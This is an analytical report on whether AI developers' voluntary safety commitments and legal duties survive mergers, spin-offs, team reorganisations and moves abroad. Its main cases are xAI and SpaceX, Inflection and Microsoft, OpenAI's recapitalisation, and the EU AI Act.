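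Later documents suggest that Musk was describing a plan or a brand rather than a completed legal step. SpaceX's *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on 3 June for its stock market listing, still defines "xAI" as X.AI Holdings LLC together with its subsidiaries. *xAI is now officially known as SpaceXAI* (Moon, 2026) reported on 7 July that xAI's X account had announced the official rebranding. A month later, *SpaceX details $350 million in probable litigation losses over AI, privacy, IP* (Swift, 2026) still called xAI a subsidiary of SpaceX. This is a journalist's description rather than a company register entry, but it is consistent with the filing.

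It is less clear which legal entity develops xAI's Grok models. The glossary in SpaceX's filing calls Grok "our family of frontier models", where "our" covers SpaceX and all its consolidated subsidiaries. The filing also defines an AI segment made up of computing, Grok and the social network X, but a segment is a unit for reporting results and can't sign anything. The best evidence is the safety framework that took effect on 30 June, in which xAI (2026) gives its legal name as "xAI LLC" and refers to Grok as its model. xAI LLC is probably an operating company under the holding company, X.AI Holdings LLC, though neither the framework nor the glossary connects the two.

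Investors get much clearer information about xAI's legal troubles. According to Berg, when Musk announced the merger, xAI already faced a lawsuit over sexually explicit images made with Grok and a demand from California's attorney general that it stop producing them. By April, SpaceX was warning in a draft prospectus that it could lose access to some markets because of such investigations, as reported in Reuters' *SpaceX warns that inquiries into sexually abusive AI imagery may hurt market* (2026). MLex's *SpaceX unit xAI faces intense regulatory scrutiny, says initial US S-1 filing* (2026) reports that the prospectus made public in May also listed the EU's AI Act and the California and New York laws on frontier AI as risks for the xAI subsidiary.

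In August, SpaceX disclosed that it had set aside $354 million for litigation losses it considered probable and could reasonably estimate, according to MLex's *SpaceX, xAI disclose $354 million in accruals for probable litigation losses* (2026). The figure covers the whole group, so xAI's share may be much smaller, and a parent's consolidated accounts don't show which subsidiary owes the money. Still, securities law gave SpaceX a reason to track the legal claims that came with xAI and tell investors about them. A company that abandons a voluntary safety promise may have nothing comparable to report.

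### Three versions of the framework

xAI changed its safety framework twice during this period. xAI (2025) published a Risk Management Framework on 20 August 2025. On 30 December, just before SB 53 took effect, xAI (2025) issued a revised version called the Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework and declared that it complied with the California law. The version of 30 June 2026 kept the new title. It came into force almost five months after the merger and a week before the rebranding.

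| Clause | August 2025 | December 2025 | June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who is bound | "xAI" | "xAI" | "xAI LLC", shortened to "xAI" |
| Severe harm | More than 100 deaths or over $1 billion in damage | Death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or over $1 billion in damage | Four risk areas taken from the EU code, with no figures |
| Restricted biology and chemistry questions | Model must answer fewer than 1 in 20 | Same | No figure |
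| Dishonesty on the MASK test | Must be below 1 in 2 | Same | No figure |
| Outside review | xAI "may" show unredacted reports to vetted testers or government agencies | Same | Section removed |
| Decision to release | Benefits may outweigh the risk shown by a benchmark | Same | xAI must first judge the risks acceptable |
| Attackers to guard against | Motivated non-state actors | Same | Also insiders and state-sponsored actors |

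The December revision mostly adapted the August text to California law. xAI adopted the state's definition of catastrophic risk, which lowered the number of casualties needed from 100 to 50 and counted serious injuries as well as deaths. It also required the staff responsible for particular risks to carry out periodic audits, and it kept both of the August text's numerical thresholds.

The June version is a more thorough rewrite, and parts of it are stricter. xAI now promises to fully assess its frontier models at least once a year, and requires an acceptable level of risk before public release. It has also added manipulation as a fourth area of risk. The earlier versions discussed only malicious use and loss of control, and they left room for xAI to release a model despite a bad benchmark result if the expected benefits were large enough.

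Outsiders have lost most of what they could check, though. Critics used the threshold on dishonesty against xAI over its coding model in 2025. Under the June version, xAI compares its models with "risk tiers" and safety margins but doesn't publish a number for either. It also no longer names its benchmarks. Earlier versions listed several, including a virology test and a set of 40 cybersecurity challenges, so readers could at least look up how other companies' models had done on them.

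A smaller edit fits the same pattern. The earlier frameworks said that xAI worked with government bodies, testing firms, other companies and academics to identify the critical steps in an attack that its safeguards should block. The June version keeps most of that passage but says only that xAI "works to identify" the steps. xAI may well still consult outsiders, since it lists expert interviews and red-teaming by human experts among its methods, but the framework no longer includes a general statement that outsiders help identify these steps.

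The loss of the section on third-party review matters less than it might seem, because the section didn't oblige xAI to publish or share anything. It said only that xAI "may" publish certain results and "may" show fuller versions to vetted testers and agencies.

This is an amendment that xAI could have made without being bought, and the merger probably had little to do with it. Much of the text is unchanged, including the description of safety training and the division of model behaviour into abuse potential, concerning propensities and dual-use capabilities. The new vocabulary comes from the EU code, as xAI acknowledges in its footnotes. The company may also give European regulators figures that it doesn't publish.

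The merger makes the first line of the table more important. The earlier frameworks did not define "xAI", so a reader could take it to mean the whole business. A promise by xAI LLC is clearer, because a regulator knows whom to ask about it, but it is also narrower. If SpaceX moved Grok's training to another subsidiary, the June framework, read literally, would still apply only to xAI LLC.

### Who holds the promises now

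The EU code is the clearest case. The European Commission still listed the signatory as "xAI" in early September 2026, two months after the rebranding, and the June framework closely follows the code's approach to risk, so the company is behaving as though its signature still counts. The signed form may identify the exact entity. If X.AI Holdings Corp. signed, any legal effect of the signature passed to X.AI Holdings LLC in the merger. No transfer was needed if the signatory was an operating company.

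The White House accord came after both the merger and the rebranding, so SpaceX did not have to inherit it from the old company. But Musk reportedly signed for xAI, a name the business had officially dropped in July, and the White House has since treated SpaceX as the signatory. SpaceX accepted the same deadlines as the other companies, which amounts to reaffirming the promise. It is still unclear whether SpaceX's external auditor will examine the company's whole AI business or only xAI LLC.

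xAI's testing agreement with the US government also dates from 2026. Reports give only the company's brand name, so outsiders can't tell whether the parent or a subsidiary agreed to the tests. The government office presumably knows whom it is dealing with.

The Seoul commitments of May 2024 have the weakest link to a current holder. xAI was one of the original signatories, and in June it published a framework, which was the main thing it had promised in Seoul. But the framework's introduction refers to the EU code and doesn't mention Seoul. If SpaceXAI stopped publishing frameworks, it could say that a company called xAI had made the promise under a different owner. It would still be the same business, but that would give nobody a legal claim. To that extent the case fits the definition of relabelling, though as a side effect of a reorganisation that had other purposes.

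No source establishes that Musk, xAI or SpaceX meant to shed a commitment. Musk said the merger was for computing in space, and the reason given in the agreement for the merger's form was tax. Even if the timing might look suspicious, a merger would have been a poor way to escape the lawsuits and investigations already under way when SpaceX bought xAI, because the surviving company takes on the old one's liabilities. xAI also made more safety promises after the merger, in the June framework and then the accord. If the company now issues a framework as SpaceXAI, the legal name in the opening paragraph will matter more than the brand on the cover.

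## A new structure: affiliates, spin-offs, and deals that move the staff but not the company

When xAI's parent company merged into a SpaceX subsidiary, its legal duties passed to the surviving company. If a developer instead keeps its old company and moves only the work to another, the company that made the promise still owes whatever it owed but no longer trains the models.

The simplest way to do this is to set up a subsidiary that employs the researchers and rents the computers. The developer still controls the work, so it can make the subsidiary keep the promise if it wants to.

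In a spin-off, the developer puts part of its business into a new company and distributes the new company's shares to its own shareholders. At first the two companies have the same owners, but neither controls the other, and a separation agreement divides the contracts between them. An audit contract that the agreement doesn't transfer stays with the old company. A joint venture has two or more parents, often with none in sole control, and each parent can argue that its safety policy covers only the models it develops itself.

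In a licence-and-hire deal, an existing company licenses another's technology and hires much of its staff. The work moves to the hiring company, while the company the staff left keeps its name, its remaining contracts and its promises.

### When courts look through separate companies

Company law treats each company as a separate person, even if one owns all of another. In *United States v. Bestfoods* (1998), a case about pollution at a chemical plant, the US Supreme Court called it a general principle that a parent isn't liable for its subsidiary's acts. Sharing some directors doesn't make the parent liable. Courts can make an exception by "piercing the corporate veil", which means treating a company and its owner as one. California lawyers usually call this the alter ego doctrine.

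A California appeals court set out the state's two-part test in *Sonora Diamond Corp. v. Superior Court* (2000). First, the parent and subsidiary must have such a unity of interest and ownership that they aren't really separate. Judges look at whether the companies mix their money, share offices and employees, ignore formalities such as board meetings, or leave the subsidiary with too little money for its business. Second, it must be unfair to treat the conduct as the subsidiary's alone. The court said an unpaid debt doesn't meet this second requirement without some conduct amounting to bad faith. Delaware's courts are generally stricter and look for fraud or a similar injustice in the use of the company form itself.

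Suppose the developer with the three-year audit contract moves all its training to a wholly owned subsidiary. The subsidiary has its own board, bank account and employment contracts, enough money to pay its bills, and a written licence for the developer's code. The auditor can show little beyond common ownership. It will also struggle to show unfairness, because the developer is solvent and could pay damages if it has broken the contract.

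The auditor's case would be much stronger if the subsidiary had no money, used the developer's staff without paying for them, and was formed a week before an inspection, and if emails showed that it was formed to avoid that inspection. Competent lawyers routinely avoid most of this, so an ordinary restructuring rarely meets the test.

The auditor also needs to use the doctrine in reverse. Most claimants want to hold a rich parent liable for a poor subsidiary's debts, but here the parent made the promise and the auditor wants to reach the subsidiary that does the work. Delaware's Court of Chancery accepted reverse piercing in principle in *Manichaean Capital v. Exela* (2021), but it set tight limits, partly because the remedy can hurt the subsidiary's own creditors and any other shareholders. After a licence-and-hire deal, the two companies usually have no common owner, so the doctrine is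 of little use.

The auditor might do better to rely on the wording of its contract. If the contract gives it access to any model trained by a company the developer controls, it doesn't need to pierce the corporate veil. Like the rules on successors, veil piercing doesn't help people who rely on a voluntary promise.

### Inflection: the signatory stayed and the work moved

Inflection AI was a small developer best known for its chatbot, Pi. Wang and colleagues list it among the seven companies that made the first White House commitments in July 2023. Microsoft was also one of the seven. In March 2024, two of Inflection's founders, Mustafa Suleyman and Karén Simonyan, left for Microsoft, and most of the company's roughly 70 staff followed. Microsoft reportedly paid about $650 million, mostly for a non-exclusive licence to Inflection's models. Inflection appointed a new chief executive and turned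 to selling AI to other businesses.

Microsoft hadn't merged with Inflection or bought it, so under the usual rules on successors it inherited none of Inflection's promises. Those stayed with Inflection, which doesn't appear to have withdrawn them. In May 2024, two months after the deal, Inflection also signed the Seoul commitments, which included a promise to publish a safety framework. METR's 2025 survey of published frontier safety policies covered twelve companies, including Microsoft but not Inflection. A company that no longer trained frontier models would have had little to put in such a policy.

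Wang and colleagues still scored Inflection as a signatory after the deal. Inflection got zero on the security of model weights, but most of the other companies did too, so the departures probably don't explain its score. They recommend tailoring commitments to particular companies or to their place in the supply chain, because some signatories had promised to guard models even though they largely didn't develop any. Inflection may have become such a company after it signed.

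Microsoft had made the same eight commitments, so on paper the researchers moved from one signatory to another. Whether those commitments covered their new models depends on which version of the scope clause applied to companies that had signed in July 2023, which is unclear. Suleyman's division released its first large in-house model, MAI-1-preview, in August 2025. It entered a popular public leaderboard in 13th place, which suggests that it was behind the industry frontier and therefore outside the July version. But it may well have outperformed Microsoft's own earlier models, which would bring it within the September version.

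Britain's competition regulator, the Competition and Markets Authority, decided in September 2024 that the team and its know-how, together with the licence, amounted to enough of a business for the deal to count as a merger. It then cleared the merger because it saw no realistic prospect of a substantial loss of competition. British merger law let the regulator judge the deal by what had been transferred rather than by its legal form, but the White House commitments gave nobody a similar power.

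Other well-known deals of this type have moved people to companies that had made more commitments than the ones they left. In 2024, Amazon hired much of the staff of Adept, and Google hired the founders of Character.AI. Amazon and Google had both made commitments to the White House, and neither start-up had. None of this suggests that the companies were trying to escape safety commitments. A deal in the other direction would be more worrying, because the work would move to a company that had made no commitments, leaving the signatory with commitments about work it no longer did.

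### The terms attached to OpenAI's recapitalisation

OpenAI's restructuring shows what officials can do when they have legal power over a change of structure. OpenAI, Inc., a Delaware nonprofit founded in 2015, created a for-profit subsidiary in 2019. In December 2024, OpenAI proposed to turn its business into a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must balance shareholders' interests against a stated public purpose. This company would run OpenAI's operations, while the nonprofit would focus on charitable work in areas such as health care and education. The same researchers would have kept training the same models, but the nonprofit would have lost control over both.

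The attorneys general of Delaware and California could intervene because OpenAI was a charity. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) explains that the attorney general represents a nonprofit's beneficiaries, who in OpenAI's case are "all of humanity". California's attorney general supervises charitable assets in the state. After both offices pressed OpenAI, it agreed to keep the nonprofit in control. It completed the recapitalisation on 28 October 2025. The attorneys general would have had no comparable power over a developer that had always been an ordinary company.

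Delaware attached its conditions to a statement that it did not object. California put its terms in a signed agreement, the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025). Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI’s Restructuring* (2025), an analysis by campaigners who had criticised the original plan, counts 20 concessions. The main ones on safety and oversight are:

| Subject | California | Delaware |
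|---|---|---|
| Safety decisions | The for-profit company's directors may consider only the mission, and not shareholders' financial interests | Same |
| Safety and Security Committee | Belongs to the nonprofit; reviews model development and deployment; can halt a release even when OpenAI's own risk thresholds allow it | Same |
| Committee chair | Sits on the nonprofit's board but not the company's; can attend all the company's board meetings | Same |
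| Notice of changes | 21 days before the nonprofit consents to a change of control, a new mission, weaker rights for its special shares, or a headquarters outside California; advance notice of material changes to the committee's authority | Advance notice of significant changes in corporate governance |
| Continuing oversight | Senior company staff available to meet officials quarterly, and members of a nonprofit board committee twice a year; annual public reports; outside experts at the nonprofit's expense | Parallel terms, according to Not For Private Gain |
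| Who can enforce | The attorney general, in San Francisco Superior Court | The attorney general, on behalf of the nonprofit's beneficiaries |

Several of the terms would make relabelling harder. The safety committee oversees OpenAI's "controlled affiliates", so OpenAI couldn't avoid its oversight by moving a training run into a subsidiary. The rule on safety decisions applies to the committee "or any successor committee", so renaming the committee wouldn't avoid the rule. The company needs the nonprofit's written approval to sell material assets. It also needs approval for changes to its charter or bylaws that would disproportionately harm the nonprofit's special rights, including changes made through a merger.

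But the terms don't cover a joint venture that OpenAI doesn't control, because it isn't a controlled affiliate. A deal like Inflection's might not need the nonprofit's approval, because staff who resign aren't assets that a company can sell. The nonprofit must approve a "Deemed Liquidation Event". Start-up charters often define that term to include an exclusive licence of substantially all of a company's assets, but Microsoft's licence from Inflection was non-exclusive. OpenAI's full documents may define the term differently.

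The nonprofit also keeps control only while it holds a special class of shares, and its own board decides whether to give them up. California's attorney general gets 21 days' notice of the most important changes, and the notice doesn't count until it is complete. He has no veto, so his office might have to go to court to stop a change.

Only the attorney general and the nonprofit are parties to the California agreement, so a worried employee or a rival presumably can't enforce it. It affects the for-profit company mainly through the nonprofit's control, the company's own charter and contracts between the two. It is still much firmer than AI developers' voluntary commitments, because it names the legal entity that made the promise and the court that would hear a dispute, and neither side can end it without the other's written consent.

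Critics doubt that the nonprofit will use its powers. Robert Weissman of the advocacy group Public Citizen calls its control "illusory" because he sees no evidence that it has ever imposed its values on the business (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2025). When the restructuring took effect, all but one of the nonprofit's directors also sat on the company's board. The states required a second director from outside the company's board within a year, but Not For Private Gain worries that people with duties to both organisations will find it hard to keep those duties separate.

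Not For Private Gain also points out that OpenAI hasn't published a September 2024 document that sets out some of the safety committee's powers. The nonprofit also has a financial reason to favour speed, since it will receive more shares if the company's share price rises at least tenfold within 15 years. Even so, the group calls the outcome a substantial improvement on the original proposal, mainly because the nonprofit can block unsafe releases.

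OpenAI dropped some earlier promises in the recapitalisation. It had said the nonprofit would govern artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can match people at most valuable work, and had capped investors' profits so that any enormous gains would go to the nonprofit. The nonprofit now has no special right to govern AGI beyond its powers over safety and board appointments, and the caps are gone. OpenAI made these changes publicly and under its own name, so they are closer to amendment than to relabelling.

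### Musk's attempt to enforce the founding promises

As a donor, Elon Musk tried to enforce OpenAI's founding promises. He gave the nonprofit $38 million in its early years and sued in 2024, accusing its leaders of breaching a charitable trust, which is a legal duty to use donated property for a particular charitable purpose. Gold and Delouya (2026) report in *Musk loses case against OpenAI* that he wanted the court to undo the restructuring, remove Altman and Brockman from leadership, and return more than $130 billion to the nonprofit.

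Musk's first difficulty was showing that the promise had legal force. In March 2025, Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers refused to block OpenAI's restructuring while the case continued. Courthouse News reported that Musk had emails about his donations but no contract or gift document setting out terms. The judge rejected OpenAI's claim that there was no evidence of specific commitments, but she wrote that whether the parties had created a charitable trust "remains a toss-up", as quoted in Law360's *Musk Fails To Block OpenAI From Turning Into For-Profit Entity*.

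The trial in spring 2026 didn't settle the question, because the jury decided that Musk had missed the three-year deadline to sue. Daily Journal's *Jurors never reached Musk's allegations that OpenAI abandoned nonprofit mission* (2026) reports his argument that the breach wasn't complete, or that he didn't know about it, until Microsoft's 2023 investment removed the profit caps. OpenAI replied that his direct donations had ended in 2017 and that its for-profit arm had existed since 2019. After three weeks of testimony, the jurors took less than two hours to side with OpenAI. Their verdict was advisory, but the judge adopted it.

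OpenAI's lawyer, William Savitt, called this a "substantive" decision and said Musk had saved up his claims to use against a competitor. OpenAI had also argued that his donations carried no commitment to remain a nonprofit. Musk's lawyer, Steven Molo, said that the jury had made no finding on the alleged breach and that he planned to appeal. Musk lost his claims, but the court didn't decide whether OpenAI had made an enforceable promise or broken one.

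An appeal could still reopen the case. According to Mondaq's *AI世纪诉讼未完待续*, a Chinese-language account written after 10 August, Musk had asked for a separate final judgment so that he could appeal before the rest of the lawsuit ended. The court hadn't granted his request, and he hadn't filed an appeal. His competition claims were continuing, and the judge had appointed a mediator to try to settle the whole dispute.

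The time limit makes it hard to challenge a gradual restructuring. OpenAI, for example, set up its for-profit arm in 2019, removed the profit caps later, and recapitalised in 2025. Someone who sues after the first step may have little harm to show, but waiting until the change is complete may mean missing the deadline. Time limits protect companies and investors from defending old decisions indefinitely, so a court can't ignore them just because a promise was important.

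Musk was also unusually well placed to sue, because he had helped found OpenAI, given it money and kept correspondence with its leaders. A member of the public who had only read a developer's safety policy would have a much weaker claim to a legal interest in it.

### When a promise depends on a team

A developer can also reorganise the people responsible for a promise without changing any company. OpenAI's preparedness team assessed whether its models posed catastrophic risks and designed ways to contain them. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks*, relayed a Financial Times report that OpenAI had disbanded the team at the end of July and that senior staff in existing teams had taken over its work, with separate people responsible for biological and cyber risks. The company reportedly described this as streamlining before a stock market listing.

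An OpenAI spokesperson denied the report, saying, "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team." The company said it had strong research leaders for cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and AI self-improvement, all of whom reported to Saachi Jain, its head of safety. On 18 August, The Next Web added the denial to Constantin's article and acknowledged that it should have asked OpenAI for comment before publication. The Financial Times had not withdrawn its report.

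Both accounts describe a division of responsibility by subject, but they differ on whether the people doing this work still form a preparedness team. Constantin argued that no single team now had the whole picture, but OpenAI's statement suggests that Jain may have it. Neither account shows that OpenAI stopped running any particular test, and nobody appears to have lost a job.

OpenAI's safety framework is a promise by the company, so it continues to apply whoever runs the tests. A reorganisation matters more when a promise gives a particular team resources or authority. In July 2023, OpenAI said it would devote a fifth of the computing power it had secured by then to controlling AI much smarter than people, and it set up a "superalignment" team to lead the work. It dissolved the team in May 2024 after both its leaders left, and said it would integrate the work into its wider research. OpenAI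 could still provide the computing power without the team, but outsiders could no longer ask whether one identifiable group had received its share.

The attorneys general's terms protect the safety committee against this kind of change better than they protect the staff below it. OpenAI must give California advance notice of a material change to the committee's authority, but the agreement doesn't specifically require it to report a reorganisation of the people who test the models. Not For Private Gain had urged OpenAI to give the committee full-time staff and outside experts, because part-time directors can't realistically supervise a company with thousands of employees on their own. If the committee has to rely on separate reports about biological, cyber and self-improvement risks, someone still has to judge whether the model is safe as a whole. California's officials can use their quarterly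 meetings with the company to ask who makes that judgment.

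## A new jurisdiction: what moving abroad changes and what it does not

Under its agreement with California, OpenAI must give the attorney general advance notice of any plan to move its headquarters out of the state. But a developer can move more than its headquarters. It might be incorporated in one country, employ its researchers in a second, train its models in a third and sell them everywhere else. Different laws apply in each place, so whether a developer escapes any of them by moving abroad depends on what it moves.

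### Four things that can move

The place of incorporation determines which company law governs the developer, and often which officials can supervise it. Delaware's attorney general had a say in OpenAI's restructuring because the nonprofit was a Delaware corporation. Many jurisdictions let a company change its place of incorporation while remaining the same legal person, and a company that moves this way keeps its existing obligations. If the developer instead sets up a new company abroad and transfers the work to it, the rules on affiliates and successors determine the new company's obligations.

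Staff come under the law of the country where they work. Its government can question them, protect them if they report wrongdoing, or stop them from leaving. The computers used for training come under local law too, and officials can inspect a data centre or cut off its power. The United States restricts exports of advanced AI chips, so a developer may need a licence before it can train abroad.

A finished model is easier to move, because its weights are just a large file. In January 2025, the Biden administration issued a rule that would have required licences for some exports of the most powerful closed models. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would rescind the rule and not enforce it.

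Product laws usually apply to whatever a company sells in a country, wherever the company is based. A Chinese toymaker has to meet European safety standards to sell toys in Europe, and the EU's AI Act applies to AI developers in much the same way.

| What moves | Rules that depend on it | What a move changes |
|---|---|---|
| Place of incorporation | Company and charity law | Which officials supervise the company's structure, unless the old ones can block the move or attach terms |
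| Staff | Employment and criminal law, whistleblower protection, controls on technical know-how | Which government can question or detain them |
| Computers | Inspection powers, energy and planning law, chip export controls | Who can enter the building; export controls may still apply to the chips |
| Market served | Product law, including the AI Act | Whether the developer has duties for new models there, at the price of losing the customers |

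A voluntary safety promise usually doesn't depend on where a developer's staff or computers are, because the signatory makes it as an organisation. A developer that keeps its legal identity could move its researchers to Dubai and its computers to Norway, and the promise would stay the same. Checking whether the developer keeps it might become harder, particularly for an evaluator whose agreement covers only one office.

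### How the AI Act reaches developers outside the EU

The EU AI Act covers providers that place general-purpose AI models on the EU market, wherever they are established (*Article 2*, artificialintelligenceact.eu). General-purpose models, such as the ones behind chatbots, can do a wide range of tasks. According to the definition on the website of the Bundesnetzagentur, a German regulator, a provider is whoever develops such a model, or has it developed, and puts it on the market "under its own name or trademark", even if it gives the model away.

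A developer can't avoid being the provider just by paying a contractor to train the model. Rebranding doesn't help either, since the new brand is still the developer's own. The definition of a provider doesn't depend on where the engineers or computers are.

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) give examples of what counts as placing a model on the market, including offering it for download, through a cloud service or inside a phone app. The Commission acknowledges that the guidelines aren't binding and that only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. But the Commission enforces the Act's rules on these models and says it will follow its own interpretation.

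Place of incorporation matters in one respect, because a provider established outside the EU must appoint an authorised representative inside it before placing a model on the market there. If a French developer moved its company to the United States and kept selling in France, it would keep its existing duties and also have to appoint a representative. Friedl (2025), writing for the law firm Taylor Wessing, notes that EU laws on data protection, online services and medical devices take a similar approach.

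The representative must keep the model's technical documentation available to the authorities for ten years, according to The Art of Service's *EU AI Act EUAI-Art.54*. Under the legal text in *Article 54 authorised representatives of providers of general purpose AI models*, the authorities can deal with the representative in addition to the provider or instead of it. If the representative has reason to think the provider is breaking its obligations, it must resign and immediately tell the EU's AI Office why. A developer could still hire a representative willing to overlook violations, but it would be asking that firm to break the law too.

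A provider that withdraws from the voluntary code of practice still has all its duties under the EU AI Act. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, every provider must prepare technical documentation, give information to companies that build on the model, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data, subject to some exemptions for open-source models. Providers of models with "systemic risk" must also evaluate them, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft. The Act presumes systemic risk once training has used more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (FLOP, the basic arithmetic steps of computing).

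A company that leaves the code may lose a chance of a lower fine, because the European Commission may treat commitments carried out under the code as a reason to reduce one. The Commission can also approve a code in a way that gives it "general validity within the Union", in which case it would presumably matter much less who had signed.

### When a modified model gets a new provider

A developer might try a less obvious form of relabelling, in which an affiliate gives an existing model some further training, renames it and presents itself as the provider of a new product. The Commission's guidelines make this difficult, though they weren't written to address corporate reorganisations.

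The Commission considers a company that modifies someone else's model to be the provider of the modified version only if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. Its rough test is whether the modification used more than a third as much computing power as went into the original. If the original took 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, the threshold would be 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, and a modification that used 5 × 10²⁴ would fall well below it.

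The answer changes if the modifier neither knows nor can estimate the original model's training compute. For a model with systemic risk, the threshold is then a third of 10²⁵ FLOP, or about 3.3 × 10²⁴, and the same modification would be enough. But an affiliate could not plausibly claim not to know its parent's figures.

This test applies only to a company that is distinct from the original provider and isn't acting on its behalf. Otherwise, the Commission treats all development after the main training run starts as part of the same model's lifecycle. The law firm Orrick emphasises in its commentary *EU Commission* (2025) that the original provider's later changes never create a new model, however much computing power they use. An affiliate that fine-tunes a model on its parent's instructions is probably acting on the parent's behalf, so the parent would remain the provider. The rules on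 modification don't mention corporate groups, but the Commission suggests that control of the weights may matter.

If the affiliate really is independent and passes the test, it takes on duties of its own. Its documentation has to cover only the modification. But if the original model had systemic risk, the Commission presumes the new one does too, and the affiliate must notify the Commission and assess the risks.

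Small modifications by an unrelated company are the weak point. Training a model to stop refusing dangerous requests takes very little computing power, and the Commission expects few modifications to reach the one-third mark at present. The mark is only an indication, so the Commission could argue that a small change had significantly increased systemic risk. The company could reasonably reply that it had relied on the published number.

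### A developer that moves its model and keeps selling in Europe

Suppose a US developer has signed the EU code and sells a model in Europe. It sets up an affiliate in Switzerland, which is outside the EU, and hands over the weights of its next model. The affiliate, which hasn't signed the code, sells the new model to European customers under a new brand.

Nothing changes for the old model, because the US parent has already placed it on the EU market and is its provider. The affiliate is the provider of the new model if the parent trained it on the affiliate's behalf. If the parent developed the new model for itself and the affiliate builds it into a chatbot for Europeans, the parent is normally the provider, even though it supplied the model outside the EU.

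The parent could try to change that result by stating that nobody may use the model in the EU. Under the guidelines, if a developer excludes the EU market "in a clear and unequivocal way" and another company builds the model into a product and sells it there, that company becomes the provider instead of the developer. But the exclusion isn't very clear if the parent's own affiliate is making the EU sales. Even if the Commission accepted the exclusion, the affiliate would have the provider's duties and would need the parent's training records to fulfil them.

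The developer's new model therefore no longer comes from a company that signed the code, but the Act still applies to it. The move may have lowered the maximum fine, though, which is 3% of global annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A parent with a turnover of €20 billion could owe up to €600 million. If the provider is instead an affiliate with a turnover of €200 million, the maximum is €15 million, because 3% of its turnover is only €6 million.

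That calculation assumes only the affiliate's turnover counts. EU competition law often treats a parent and its subsidiaries as one business when setting fines, and the Commission might argue for the same approach here. The guidelines' summary of the fines doesn't settle the question. The Commission can also order a provider to reduce a model's risks or withdraw it from the market, and those orders would hurt the group whichever company received them.

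### The same developer after it stops selling there

Suppose both companies leave the European market. They block European users, and their licences forbid customers from using the new model in the EU or building it into products for sale there. Neither company has a provider's duties for the model, because neither has placed it on the EU market. If a Canadian customer ignores the licence and sells a product containing the model in Germany, the customer becomes the provider. Paul, Weiss' *EU Commission publishes guidelines on general purpose AI obligations*, another law firm's commentary, describes this as a possible "safe harbour" for developers with no intention of entering the EU market.

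The withdrawal has to be genuine. The Commission also counts a model as placed on the market if a company uses it internally for processes "essential for providing a product or service to third parties". A developer that stopped selling the model but used it to run an accounting service for European businesses would probably still be its provider.

The Act also covers foreign providers and users of AI *systems*, meaning finished applications, if people use the output in the EU. A Swiss consultancy that uses a system to screen job applicants for a Paris employer could have duties under the Act. This rule doesn't cover general-purpose models themselves, so it wouldn't restore the developer's duty to assess its model for systemic risk.

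A developer that leaves the European market escapes a legal duty but loses all its European revenue. This is closer to exit than to relabelling, because customers notice when a product disappears. Europeans would still face some of the model's most serious risks, since a pandemic or a large cyberattack can start anywhere. The developer's promises to the White House would be unaffected, because they never depended on European sales.

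### Manus and the state it had left

Manus is an AI agent that carries out tasks such as browsing the web and writing reports. Its developer, Butterfly Effect, had offices in Beijing and Wuhan before it rebranded Manus as a Singapore company in summer 2025 and laid off staff in China, according to *Facebook parent Meta to unwind US$2 billion Manus AI deal* (2026). The Decoder's *China blocks Meta's $2 billion acquisition of AI startup Manus* reports that the headquarters and core team moved to Singapore after a funding round led by the US investment firm Benchmark.

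Meta, an American company, bought Manus, formally a Singaporean one, that December for more than $2 billion. Chinese regulators began reviewing the purchase in January 2026, and in March they barred two of the co-founders from leaving China. In April, the National Development and Reform Commission, China's main economic planning agency, prohibited the foreign investment and ordered the parties to cancel the deal. Meta maintained that the purchase "complied fully with applicable law", according to *Manus splits from Meta after China orders reversal of $2bn deal* (2026).

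It wasn't obvious that the order would work, because the deal had closed and Meta had already built some of the technology into its own products. Someone briefed on the Chinese agency's thinking told the Financial Times that a completed purchase is hard to reverse, so the order was mostly a warning against similar deals and a source of leverage before a summit between Xi Jinping and Donald Trump.

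Meta complied anyway. In June, Stan (2026) reported in *Meta cuts Manus off from data systems, begins unwinding deal* that Meta had put up a data firewall and told its staff to phase Manus out, while the founders were looking for $1 billion to buy the company back. On 11 August, Manus announced that it was becoming independent again and would delete some users' data from the period since Meta's purchase to meet "regulatory requirements in specific parts of the world".

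The dispute concerned China's control of technology developed there. Beijing had called the sale a "conspiratorial" attempt to hollow out the country's technology base. The dispute did not involve a safety pledge, and the reports don't establish that Manus moved to escape one.

The Manus case shows that reincorporating elsewhere may not protect a company from a government that still has other leverage over it. Manus had moved its headquarters and core team, but two of its founders were within reach of the Chinese authorities, and China had binding powers over foreign investment that it was willing to use. A government trying to preserve a voluntary safety promise might have neither the legal power nor the same determination, and the case offers no evidence on whether it would succeed.

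### Internal use, unpaid fines and promises to one government

The AI Act is weakest where a developer doesn't sell anything. It excludes research, testing and development before a model reaches the market, as well as models developed and used solely for scientific research. A laboratory outside the EU could train a very capable model, use it only to speed up its own AI research, and have no obligations under the Act. The model could still be stolen or cause harm while the laboratory was using it.

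The European Commission, however, expects a developer that plans to sell its model in Europe to assess systemic risk from the start of the main training run. The developer must also notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that training will pass 10²⁵ FLOP, and it may learn this before the run begins. Two developers could therefore run identical training with only one under supervision, because the other says it has no plans to sell in Europe. Even if that is true, the developer could change its mind a year later.

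Collecting fines from a company abroad is also a problem. The Commission has been able to fine providers of general-purpose models since August 2026, but American courts traditionally won't enforce another government's penalties. Data protection authorities in several European countries fined Clearview AI, a US facial-recognition company, for collecting photographs of their residents. After the Dutch authority announced a fine of €30.5 million in 2024, Clearview replied that it had no place of business or customers in the EU and that the decision was unenforceable. The authority said it would look into holding the company's directors personally responsible.

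A developer with many European customers is in a weaker position than Clearview because the Commission can threaten the developer's sales. The EU has few other companies to pursue instead. The law firm Freshfields points out that the Act's importer and distributor categories apply only to AI systems, not general-purpose models. An authorised representative has its own duties, but they don't make it liable for the provider's fines.

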